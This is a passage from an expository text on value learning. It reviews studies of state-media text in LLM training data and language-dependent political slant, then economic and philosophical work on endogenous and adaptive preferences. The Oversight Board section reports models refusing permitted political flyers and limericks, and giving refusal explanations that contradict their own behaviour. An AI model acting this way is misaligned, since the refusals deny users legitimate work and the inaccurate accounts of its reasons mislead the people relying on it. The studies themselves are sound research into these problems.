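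About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text. That is 41 times the number of documents from the Chinese Wikipedia site. The share was higher, from 3 to 24 percent, among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Most matches weren't full reprints, and many were web pages that mixed a passage of official wording with unrelated material.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the official wording. In *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), a summary by Princeton's public policy school, Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says the same phrases pass through newspapers, apps and reposts until they look like ordinary web text. In the town example, each of these pages would count as another supporter.

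Companies don't publish their training data, so in the second study the researchers looked for traces of it in commercial models. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and a similar number typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether its output closely matched the rest. GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state-media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. This is good evidence that the wording was in the models' training data, but not that it came from a government site.

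The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining with up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news about similar topics from the same years, and a third on a random sample of other Chinese web text. They then gave every version the same question-answering training in English. GPT-4o judged which answers were more favorable to the Chinese government, without being told to consider whether the answers were true.

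After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original model nearly 80 percent of the time when prompted in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made its answers more favorable, but less so. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web text answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

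This experiment is the paper's clearest evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed only the text and kept everything else the same. It doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the official articles last, and text used late in training tends to influence a model more. Its training data also included little other Chinese text to balance them.

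### Different answers in different languages

If official text shapes a commercial model in the same way, the model should describe the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each came from. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favorable 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

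The researchers then used AI judges to compare more models. The answer from the Chinese prompt was more favorable 68.8 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, so the larger model from each company showed the larger gap. Correcting the AI verdicts for possible bias, using a sample of human verdicts, hardly changed the results. Some of the models also favored Russia and North Korea more in Chinese, but not Britain or the United States.

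In the fifth study, the researchers repeated the test with questions that real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party. They used 822 prompts from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern.

The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its official language, so the country's own media probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. The researchers asked about 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favorable the answers in its local language tended to be. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical. The pattern mostly held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese.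 As a check, they also asked about the United States and China, and the pattern didn't appear.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation across 37 countries can't establish the cause. People might write more warmly about their own country even without government influence. The researchers argue that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but that media control best explains all six together. They acknowledge that they captured only part of the text the Chinese government influences, which would make their count of matching documents too low. They also note that nobody has an otherwise identical commercial model that never saw such text for comparison. They found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (2026), *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech*.

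English text isn't a neutral record of Chinese opinion either. Even the list experiments that found a lot of concealment in China found majority support for the central government. A favorable answer in Chinese could therefore be closer to what most people in China think than a hostile one in English. The difference between languages shows that the two bodies of text are slanted differently, but measuring how far either one departs from private opinion would require separate evidence of that opinion.

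An institution's influence isn't always a distortion. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies also affect what models say. Few people would want a developer to give an official vaccine schedule less weight just because a government wrote it and many websites copied it.

The researchers ran most of these tests on models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, describes a later replication on current models for the project's companion website. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favorable answers in the local language was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Every current model was still more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Newer models also completed far more of the official phrases, but they completed more of the ordinary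 phrases too, so the increase doesn't mean that developers are now using a larger share of official text.

### Models that decline to criticize

A model can also distort the record by refusing to write something. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through a trust, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* The Board tested models through developer interfaces, so people using chatbot apps may see different behavior. News reports nevertheless described it as a study of chatbots.

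The Board tested 10 models from six companies in March 2026. Its researchers chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place they named four targets, such as the president or the government as a whole. They sent every model seven requests about each target, five times each, in English and from an Australian internet address. Technical failures reduced the number of responses from a possible 14,000 to 13,524.

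Two of the requests were for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14 percent of these requests when they concerned the permissive places and 34 percent when they concerned the restrictive ones. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
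| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The difference didn't appear for every type of request. Models refused to give a yes-or-no opinion 41 percent of the time for both groups of places, and they refused nearly all requests that involved violence. The sample of places was small, and a country's laws only roughly predicted what a model would do. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer about Turkey's president, although Turkey was in the restrictive group. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 48 percent of requests about Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, compared with 8 percent for the other permissive places.

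When models did give opinions, they were more likely to say there was no good reason to protest if the government was restrictive. The Board counted such answers as favorable to the government, but in 57 percent of those about restrictive governments, the model's explanation mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive ones. A value learner that used these answers as evidence of approval would often mistake concern about danger for support.

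### Training text or rules for developers

A government can influence a model indirectly through the text it learns from, or directly through rules the developer must follow. Developers may also choose to be cautious to avoid lawsuits or accusations of bias. A refusal leaves a gap in the record, whereas a model trained on slanted text gives an answer that looks complete. Developers can also drop a rule more easily than they can undo the effects of training text. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is difficult to remove the influence of particular documents without making the model worse.

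The Llama experiment shows that text alone can be enough to make a model favor China more, since nobody gave that model any rules about China. Rules are more likely to matter when a model leans the same way in every language. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has to follow Chinese regulations. Its R1 model was more favorable to China than GPT-4o on 99 percent of the prompts, in both Chinese and English, and Messing found that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China of nine models in both languages. A rule explains this better than text does, because text usually has its strongest effect in the language it is written in. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the Llama experiment also had some effect in English and DeepSeek may use more official Chinese text than its American competitors do.

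The causes of the Oversight Board's results are harder to identify. Most of the models came from American companies, and the requests were in English, so neither Thai law nor the language of the prompt easily explains why a model wouldn't criticize the king of Thailand. Google's two models probably share much of their training text, yet one refused 30 percent of the requests about restrictive places and the other refused none. This suggests that the difference arose in later training, when developers teach a model which requests to refuse. The Board similarly attributes the more consistent patterns to this later stage and the weaker ones to training text, but says it can't determine the cause.

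The Board warns that models' own explanations are not reliable accounts of why they refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Xi, saying it wouldn't write one against any political leader, but then wrote one against President Donald Trump and another against King Charles III in all five attempts. Gemini 3 Pro explained a refusal by citing Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy.

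The two causes may also work together. Suppose a developer trains a model to avoid putting people in danger, without mentioning any country. The model's training data includes many reports of Thais going to prison for insulting their king, and none of Britons going to prison for insulting theirs. The model then refuses to write the Thai flyer but writes the British one, even though the developer never intended to protect the Thai king and the reports were accurate. The same process could explain the refusals about Taiwan, if the training data describes criticism there as sensitive for other reasons.

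Researchers could separate the text's influence from the developer's by asking a model the same questions, in several languages, before and after the developer trains it to answer users. A slant that was already there would come from the text, and one that appeared only afterward would come from the developer's choices or from their interaction with the text. Outsiders can do this only when a company publishes both versions, and most of the models in the Board's study are closed.

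## Preferences that institutions change

The methods described so far are meant to recover opinions that people hold but hide. They don't help when an institution has changed the opinions themselves.

Most economists have assumed for convenience that preferences are given, not endogenous. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, gathered evidence against this assumption from psychology, anthropology and experimental economics. He defines preferences broadly, as everything about a person, other than her beliefs and abilities, that explains what she does in a particular situation. This includes her tastes, values, habits and addictions, and the way she sees the situation.

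### From institutions to preferences

Bowles describes five ways economic institutions can affect preferences. One is changing how people see a choice. In experiments by Hoffman and colleagues, one player proposed how to divide $10 with another. Proposers offered less when they had won their role in a trivia quiz and the instructions called the division an exchange, although the money at stake was the same. Bowles thinks market-like settings bring out selfish behavior that people were already capable of. He knew of no evidence that such effects last once the setting changes.

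Rewards can also change how much people like an activity for its own sake. In a field experiment with 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, Upton offered money to only some of them. Among people who had often given blood before, those offered money were much less likely to donate. An analyst who assumes payment simply adds to a fixed preference would have predicted the opposite.

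Institutions affect which habits are worth having. Wholesale rice buyers in Thailand could easily check the quality of the rice, so they could trade with strangers. Buyers of raw rubber couldn't judge its quality at the time of sale, so they dealt with sellers they trusted. A reputation for honesty is worth more in the rubber trade, and Bowles argues that honest habits should therefore spread more easily in such markets than in anonymous ones.

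People also carry lessons from work into the rest of their lives. Kohn and colleagues studied employed men in the United States, Japan and Poland, and found that those who made their own decisions at work also valued independence more in their children. Independent-minded men may look for such jobs, but longitudinal data suggested that the jobs also changed the men. Karasek tracked Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when many employers were redesigning jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and politics.

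Finally, institutions influence how adults bring up children. Barry, Child and Bacon compared 79 mostly nonliterate societies and found that how people made their living predicted fairly accurately whether parents trained children mainly to obey or to assert themselves. In schools, children also learn from teachers their families didn't choose.

Bowles admits that little of this evidence would convince a determined skeptic. He also doubts that deliberate indoctrination is the main influence on preferences. He compares acquiring them to acquiring an accent, which people pick up from friends and rivals more than from teachers or radio announcers.

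### Changed preferences and changed incentives

An institution may change people's behavior by changing what they want, or only by changing what they stand to gain and lose. Bowles separates the two by looking at how people behave in settings unlike the one that produced the change. A changed preference should still affect behavior there, whereas an incentive should have no effect once it is removed. Behavior after the institution has gone is often the most informative.

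Suppose the factory from the earlier examples stops punishing workers who miss rallies. Attendance had been 88 percent, which two different combinations of preference and penalty could explain. If the workers preferred staying home by 1 unit and faced an expected penalty of 3, attendance will now fall to 27 percent. If they had come to like rallies by 1 unit and the expected penalty was only 1, it will fall to 73 percent.

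One reason a preference might last is that people dislike acting against their own values and may resolve the conflict by changing the values. The psychologist Leon Festinger gave the example of a factory worker who is promoted to foreman, has to give orders, and soon adopts the opinions of other foremen. Similarly, a clerk who keeps praising the leadership at staff meetings could come to mean it.

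Another reason is that people copy each other. In a model that Bowles presents, people adopt a trait partly because it benefits them and partly because it is common. A trait that a share p of the population has will spread if

α · σ · (p − k) > (1 − α) · d.

Here d is how much better off people would be with the alternative trait, and α is the weight people give to conformity rather than to benefits. σ is the strength of the pull toward common traits, and k is the share of people with the trait at which that pull favors neither trait. Suppose α and k are one-half, σ is 1 and d is 0.3. The trait then spreads if more than 80 percent of people have it and declines if fewer do. A trait that a regime had persuaded 70 percent of people to adopt would die out after the regime fell, but one that it had persuaded 90 percent to adopt would keep spreading, even though people would be better off without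 it.

A difference that outlasts an institution doesn't prove that the institution changed anyone's preferences. The people may have been different to begin with, or those who disliked the institution may have left. The institution may also have made people poor, which would affect their incentives long after it ended. All three possibilities arise in divided Germany, the most closely studied case.

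### East and West Germans after reunification

After the Second World War, East Germans lived under a Communist government that ran the economy and kept incomes fairly equal, while West Germans lived in a market economy. In October 1990 East Germany joined the Federal Republic and adopted its political and economic system. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used this history to test whether Communism had changed what people wanted from the state. They reasoned that East Germans might have turned against a state that had controlled so much of their lives, or might have come to see it as essential.

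The data came from a large household survey in which the same people are interviewed repeatedly. In 1997 and 2002, participants answered questions about who should be responsible for the financial security of families and of people who are unemployed, sick, old or in need of care. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln counted answers of "only the state" or "mostly the state" as support for state provision. They classified people by where they had lived before reunification, even if they had since moved, and adjusted for income, education, age, occupation and family size.

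In 1997 East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to favor state provision, depending on the question. Older East Germans favored it more than younger ones, while in the West the pattern was roughly the reverse. The gap between East and West was 3 to 11 points among the youngest adults and 21 to 49 points among people born in 1930 or earlier.

Some of the gap arose because the East was poorer, so its residents had more to gain from redistribution. When the researchers accounted for government transfers to each region, the gap shrank by about a quarter. East Germans were also much more likely to believe that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out. Someone who believes this might favor state support without caring any more about the poor than other people do. The survey answers therefore reflect beliefs about how the world works as well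 as preferences in the narrower sense.

By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. If it kept closing at the same speed, it would disappear between 11 and 35 years after 1997, depending on the question. Counting from reunification, seven years before the first survey, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln forecast that complete convergence would take roughly 20 to 40 years. They estimated that about two-thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones in the survey.

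### Slower convergence, and a new generation

The survey repeated the questions in 2017. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) re-estimated the 1997 gap at 14.8 to 17.8 points and found that it had narrowed by 4.4 to 11.5 points by 2017. Most of that narrowing had happened by 2002, except on support for the unemployed, where the gap was on course to close by about 2025. On support for the sick, the gap shrank by only 1.5 points in the 15 years after 2002, to 9.8 points. At that rate it would take another 98 years to close. The same calculation gave 144 years for support for the old and 208 years for support for people in need of care.

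Nobody can sensibly extrapolate a survey trend for two centuries, so these figures are best read as a sign of how little was changing. They also show how unreliable the earlier forecast was, since it assumed people would keep changing as fast as they had in the first years.

Individual East Germans had almost stopped moving toward West German views. Between 2002 and 2017, the gap on unemployment support narrowed by 6.8 points in the full sample, but by only 0.5 points among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years. Most of the later convergence therefore came from generational change. West Germans had also come to favor state provision more in 2017 than in 1997, so the convergence wasn't simply East Germans adopting the views West Germans had held at reunification.

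Generational change may not fully erase the differences between East and West Germans. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln studied about 870 people born between 1990 and 1999, who had never lived in a divided country. Those with at least one parent from East Germany tended to favor state provision more than those without, regardless of where they were born. Being born in an eastern state made no clear difference. This suggests that parents passed on their views, and the parents' own answers predicted their children's on all five questions. The evidence on Eastern parentage is weaker, because the difference was statistically significant on only two of the five questions, and on one of those only by a lenient standard.

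The researchers also divided East Germans by their relationship to the old government. One group had belonged to the ruling party or worked in sensitive state jobs, and another had joined the protests of 1989 and 1990. In 1997 even the protesters favored state provision more than West Germans did on four of the five questions. The grouping relied on what people remembered almost 30 years after the protests, and many didn't answer. But the result suggests that people could reject the government and still share its view of what a state should provide. An analyst who inferred the protesters' views on welfare from their opposition to the government would probably have been wrong.

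Some of the preferences that East Germans seem to have formed under Communism may have formed during its collapse. The first survey took place in 1997, seven years after reunification, when many East Germans had been through rapid privatization and high unemployment. Adjusting for state unemployment rates narrowed the gap between East and West Germans that year, but it remained substantial.

### Differences that were already there

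Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, challenged the idea that the two populations were alike before the division. The Allies had agreed on the border in 1944, mostly following the old boundaries of German states and provinces, rather than drawing it at random or where their tanks stopped. The researchers compared counties on the two sides using records from before the Second World War.

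| Average across counties | Later West Germany | Later East Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of the labor force, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Communist vote, December 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% |
| Protestant share of the population, 1925 | 49% | 91% |
| Women in the labor force, 1925 | 32.5% | 38.5% |

The left was already much stronger in the East 25 years before the East German state existed. Many of the differences also appeared in counties within 100 kilometers of the later border, so comparing neighboring counties wouldn't remove them. After the war, the Soviet Union took about 1,065 Reichsmarks per person in reparations from the East, compared with 23 taken by the Western Allies from the West, so the East was already at a disadvantage when its new government took over.

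About a fifth of the East's population also left for the West between 1945 and 1961, when East Germany built the Berlin Wall. In a 1971 survey, 61 percent of these migrants had more than a basic education, compared with 39 percent of local West Germans. In later surveys, they wanted a smaller role for the state than people who had always lived in the West. Their departure would have made the East more supportive of a large role for the state and the West less so, even if Communism had never changed anyone's mind. Around half a million people moved from West to East, and Becker and colleagues think many of them were probably sympathetic to Communism.

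Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had anticipated the objection about migration, and Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln replied to the critique directly with two arguments. First, people who had lived longer under Communism differed more from West Germans of the same age, as we would expect if Communism caused the difference. Second, individuals changed their answers after reunification, which would not have happened if the gap only reflected fixed differences between the people who left and those who stayed.

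The argument from age is weaker than it looks. Everyone who left before the Wall went up was born before then, so migration directly changed the makeup of only the older generations. It could have widened the gap among older people without any effect of Communism. Older East Germans had also grown up closer to the left-wing politics of the 1920s. The argument from individual change is better, because neither migration nor prewar history can easily explain why the same people moved toward West German views between 1997 and 2002. This movement shows that life after 1990 changed people's preferences, but it doesn't show how much of the original gap Communism had created. It is also weak evidence about the part of the gap that remained in 2017.

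Comparisons within East Germany avoid some of these problems. The government treated people near the western border especially harshly, with frequent controls and the forced relocation of whole villages. Avdeenko found that after reunification, the ruling party's successor did worse there than in the rest of the East. Older political loyalties can't explain the difference, because the Communist vote in those areas before 1933 had been at least as high as elsewhere. Laudenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in investing. East Germans generally invested less in the stock market than West Germans, but those who had experienced heavy pollution or religious repression invested more than other East Germans. The same institution can apparently push people toward its values or away from them, depending on how it treats those people.

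Becker and colleagues accept that Communism had some lasting effect on political preferences, but think simple comparisons of East and West probably exaggerate it. A value learner therefore can't use the difference between two populations directly as a correction. Subtracting 15 points from East German support for state pensions to remove the effect of Communism would also remove part of a political tradition that predated it.

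### New textbooks in China

East Germans lived under a whole economic and political system, so it is hard to isolate the effect of what their government taught them. A textbook reform in China allows a narrower test. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new textbooks province by province, with the explicit aim of shaping students' political views. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared students who used the new books with students who used the old ones.

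Younger students might differ from older ones anyway, and provinces might differ from each other. Provinces introduced the new textbooks at different times, which helps separate the books' effect from these differences. Suppose agreement with a statement rises from 50 to 60 percent between one school year and the next in a province that changed its textbooks, but only from 50 to 53 percent in a province that hadn't changed them yet. If views would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both, the new books account for 7 of the 10 percentage points.

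The researchers surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had studied the new curriculum viewed China's governance more positively, had different views of democracy and were more skeptical of free markets. These were often the changes the government had wanted. The evidence that the textbooks changed behavior was mixed.

The design makes it unlikely that the students differed from the start. Those who had used the new books may have sincerely come to support the government more, or may just have learned which answers it approves of. An effect only on what students said would explain the weaker evidence on behavior, although people often don't act on sincere political views either. Students at one of China's most selective universities may also respond to textbooks differently from other people their age.

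The effect lasted from high school into university, but the same government was still in power, so this only partly tests whether the effect outlasts the institution. In Germany, Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella used the birthday cutoffs for starting school to compare East Germans of nearly the same age who had spent different amounts of time in socialist schools. An extra year of socialist schooling reduced people's chances of getting a college degree after reunification. Becker and colleagues think their criticisms don't apply to this method, because it doesn't compare East with West. But the extra year could have changed what students knew as well as what they wanted, so the result doesn't isolate a change in preferences.

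### Scarcity and fear

Hardship can also affect choices for a few weeks or even minutes. A household that can't borrow may look impatient even though its preferences haven't changed. Some psychologists also argue that worrying about money makes people worse at thinking.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Mani, Mullainathan, Shafir and Zhao published in 2013. They asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall to imagine needing either a cheap or an expensive car repair, then gave them reasoning puzzles. Poorer shoppers did worse after thinking about the expensive repair, while richer shoppers did about equally well in both cases. The researchers also tested 464 sugarcane farmers in India before the harvest, when money was short, and again afterward. The farmers did better after the harvest.

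Wicherts and Scholten reanalyzed the mall experiments using people's actual incomes instead of dividing them into rich and poor, and the finding disappeared. Mani and colleagues replied that it held up with actual incomes when they combined their experiments. O'Donnell and colleagues repeated 20 studies from the wider literature on scarcity and reported in 2021 that some clearly replicated and some clearly did not.

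Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) randomly assigned low-income Americans to take an online survey, which measured both thinking and preferences, shortly before or shortly after payday. People surveyed before payday did as well on tests of thinking as those surveyed after, and took similar risks. They were more eager to receive money immediately, but no more eager to put off unpleasant work. If being short of cash had made them impatient in general, both kinds of choice should have changed. The results fit the simpler explanation that people want money sooner when they have less of it.

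If scarcity does impair thinking, a value learner needs to correct for it differently than for a changed preference. In the logistic choice rule, distraction would lower β, which measures how reliably people choose the better option, without changing the reward function. Suppose a farmer values one seed 2 units more than another. With β = 1, he chooses it 88 percent of the time. If distraction halves β, he chooses it 73 percent of the time, and an analyst who still assumes that β is 1 will rank the seeds correctly but conclude that he values the better one only 1 unit more.

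Fear may affect preferences more directly. In a 2014 study, Callen, Isaqzadeh, Long and Sprenger asked some Afghans to recall a frightening experience and others to recall something else. Everyone then chose between gambles, and the researchers used military records to identify who had lived near attacks.

The gambles were designed to separate a general dislike of risk from a special attachment to certainty. Suppose a woman is indifferent between 150 afghanis for sure and a 70 percent chance of 450. If getting nothing is worth 0 to her and 450 is worth 1, then 150 must be worth 0.7. She is also indifferent between a coin flip that pays either 150 or 450 and a 75 percent chance of 450. Half the value of 150 plus half the value of 450 must then equal 0.75, so 150 is worth only 0.5. Under the standard theory of risk these two values should match, and the 0.2 difference is what she is willing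 to give up for certainty.

The researchers found such a preference for certainty, and it was stronger among people who had both been exposed to violence and just recalled something frightening. They randomized who recalled something frightening, so the recall probably caused part of the effect, but they could not randomize exposure to violence. The result suggests that a past experience can affect a choice more when something brings it to mind. A learner that observed these people only when they were frightened could mistake their caution for a stable attitude to risk.

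### One reward function for changing people

Most of the methods described so far assume that a person's reward function stays the same throughout the data. If an institution has changed what people want, an estimate based on this assumption can fit the data perfectly but be wrong about the history of their preferences.

The mistake that can arise in comparing two factories can also arise in studying one factory over time. Suppose a factory drops its penalty of 1 for missing rallies, and over the next decade the workers who liked rallies by 1 unit come to dislike them by 1. A learner that doesn't know how large the penalty was, and assumes that these workers always disliked rallies, will conclude that they used to attend only out of fear.

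If the learner uses the correct penalty of 1, no single preference fits both periods. With equal numbers of records from each, the best-fitting estimate is that workers dislike rallies by about 0.2. This estimate predicts attendance of 69 percent before the change and 45 percent after it, and both predictions are wrong. The analyst could tell from the poor fit that something had changed.

Using only records from after the penalty ended doesn't solve the problem either, because preferences may take years to adjust. Suppose that each year the workers move one-fifth of the remaining distance from liking rallies by 1 to disliking them by 1. They would attend 73 percent of rallies just after the penalty ended and 41 percent five years later. An analyst who looked only at the first few months would conclude that people who were free to stay home liked going to rallies. That would be true at the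 time but a poor guide to what they would want later.

A learner could instead estimate a separate preference for each period, but it would need outside evidence about the penalties. Ideally, it would also have records that follow the same people over time, as the German survey does. Without such records, it couldn't distinguish workers who changed their minds from new workers who had never liked rallies.

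Even with perfect records, the learner would have two accurate answers, because the workers liked rallies under the old rules and disliked them ten years after the rules changed. If someone asked the learner to plan next year's rallies, the later preference would be the obvious one to use. The choice is harder when the old rules are still in force and the only observable preference is the one that formed under them.

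## Adaptive preferences and when to discount them

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much a preference should count if it was partly shaped by restricted options, a question they discuss mostly under the heading of adaptive preferences.

### The fox and the grapes

The political theorist Jon Elster introduced the term in 1983 in *Sour Grapes*. In the fable, a fox finds that he can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. The fox says he doesn't want the grapes, so on this view keeping them from him does no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion is a strange reason to keep them from him. In the extreme case, if people came to want whatever they were given, every policy would satisfy them equally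 well, and their preferences couldn't help anyone choose between policies.

Elster's fox doesn't notice his own change of mind. Wanting grapes he can't have is uncomfortable, and an unconscious process working "behind the back" of the fox removes the discomfort by removing the want. This distinguishes adaptation from similar changes. A fox who had tasted the grapes and found them sour would have learned something. A fox who deliberately cultivated a taste for sweeter, lower-hanging fruit would be planning his own character, which Elster considers rational. A resigned fox would still want the grapes but stop trying to get them.

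All four foxes walk past the vine, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by that behavior alone. Giving them a ladder would help a little. The resigned fox would climb it at once, and the fox who had tasted the grapes wouldn't bother. But the self-deceived fox might try a grape and change his mind, or he might keep insisting that they were sour. The fox who had trained himself to like other fruit might also ignore the ladder.

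### Contentment under deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. Jessica Begon retells his best-known example in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015). In a 1944 survey after the Great Bengal Famine, 48.5 percent of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 percent of widows did, although they had higher rates of malnutrition and related illness. Sen attributed the difference to women being used to eating less than the men in their families and expecting poorer health. If the two groups were the same size, a health service that assigned doctors in proportion to these answers would send the widowers about 19 doctors for every one it sent the widows.

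In an editorial on health statistics, Sen compared places in the same way. Judged by how much illness people report, the United States is less healthy than the Indian state of Kerala, and Kerala is less healthy than Bihar, where health services are poor.

People may also underreport illness because they don't know they have it. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) uses a 2010 survey that asked people aged 45 and over whether a health professional had ever diagnosed them with high blood pressure or chronic lung disease, and then tested them for both. The answers missed so much disease that a researcher who used them to study how either condition affects, say, earnings would underestimate the effect by more than 80 percent. But high blood pressure often has no symptoms, so someone who never sees a doctor can truthfully answer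 no because they are uninformed, not because they have adapted to being ill.

A more direct test found little sign that poverty lowers the value people place on health. Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023), in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, asked 2,311 Indian adults to imagine living for ten years with various health problems and to say how many of those years they would give up to spend the rest in perfect health. Someone who gives up three years values life with the problem at 0.7 of perfect health. Wealth made no significant difference to the answers. People who were already ill rated the same problems worse than healthy people did, the opposite of what adaptation would predict. But imagining an illness isn't the same as living with one since childhood, so the result doesn't rule out Sen's explanation of what the widows said.

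Martha Nussbaum's best-known case is Vasanti, an Indian woman whose husband abused her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* recounts that Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but something women had to put up with. She hadn't persuaded herself that a life without abuse wasn't worth wanting, so by Elster's definition she seems closer to resignation than to adaptation. Nussbaum and Sen use "adaptive preference" more broadly, to include preferences formed by lifelong habit. A person with such a preference may never have wanted anything better.

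### Accepting bad terms with open eyes

The argument for discounting adaptive preferences is that restricted options caused them, and preferences with that kind of cause are poor evidence of what is good for a person. Anyone who wants to benefit that person should therefore give these preferences less weight.

One weakness is that people can accept oppressive conditions without any change in what they want. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. The women acknowledge that seclusion limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men. They also see benefits, since veiling signals modesty and gives them a higher standing than other Muslim women. Narayan thinks it is wrong to regard them as dupes, because they understand the bargain they are making.

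A woman who would rather go out unveiled, but veils to protect her reputation, is in much the same position as the factory worker at the rally. An analyst who wants to know what she thinks of veiling should subtract the penalty's effect on her behavior, which is different from discounting her preference. The comparison isn't perfect, because some women also value the standing that veiling gives them, which exists only because the community has the rule.

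The philosopher Serene Khader has a similar reply to Sen's example. A widow who gives her food to her children may care more about their health than her own, or may be counting on them to look after her when she is old. She would presumably choose differently if there were enough food for everyone, but her choice makes sense given what she has. An analyst who discounted it would lose good evidence of how much her children matter to her.

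The argument still holds for people whose wants really have changed, but these cases show that an analyst can't identify those people just by seeing who has accepted bad terms.

### Adaptation as evidence

It is harder to explain why limited options should make a preference unreliable. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* points out that in one sense all preferences are adaptive, since everyone takes account of what they can realistically do and have. Nussbaum gives the example of adults who gave up childhood dreams of being the world's best opera singer or basketball player. They have adapted to a limit, perhaps without noticing, and are often better off for it.

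The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes the good ones from the bad by whether the person endorses them on reflection. He concedes that the idea of reflection needs more work, because people can think hard and still endorse something irrational, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) takes no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive.

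Circumstances shape all preferences, so a rule that discounted preferences for that reason alone would leave a value learner with nothing to learn from. It is still reasonable to discount a preference that someone would have expressed whatever the option was like. The fox in Aesop's fable would have called the grapes sour whether they were or not, so his opinion is almost no evidence about the grapes.

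A fox's verdict on grapes he can't reach is almost worthless as evidence of how they taste. Suppose the grapes are equally likely to be sweet or sour. A fox who has tasted them describes them correctly nine times out of ten, so if he says they are sour, there is a 90 percent chance that they are. A fox who can't reach them calls sour grapes sour 95 percent of the time and sweet grapes sour 90 percent of the time. His verdict of "sour" raises the chance that they are sour only from 50 to about 51 percent.

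The fox who calls the grapes he can't reach sour could still be an excellent judge of the berries he eats every day. By this reasoning, we should doubt people's opinion of a life only when they reject it without having had a chance to learn about it. If a woman would have come to prefer staying at home whatever paid work was like, she can't tell us much about paid work. She may still know a great deal about running a household, including which parts of it she would hate to give up.

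All of this treats preferences as evidence of a person's good. Some philosophers think instead that a good life simply consists in getting what one wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) explains that this theory implies that someone who swaps unattainable desires for attainable ones has become better off. Defenders of the theory can avoid that conclusion only by counting some other set of desires, such as those the person would have under better conditions.

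### Judging the process or the content

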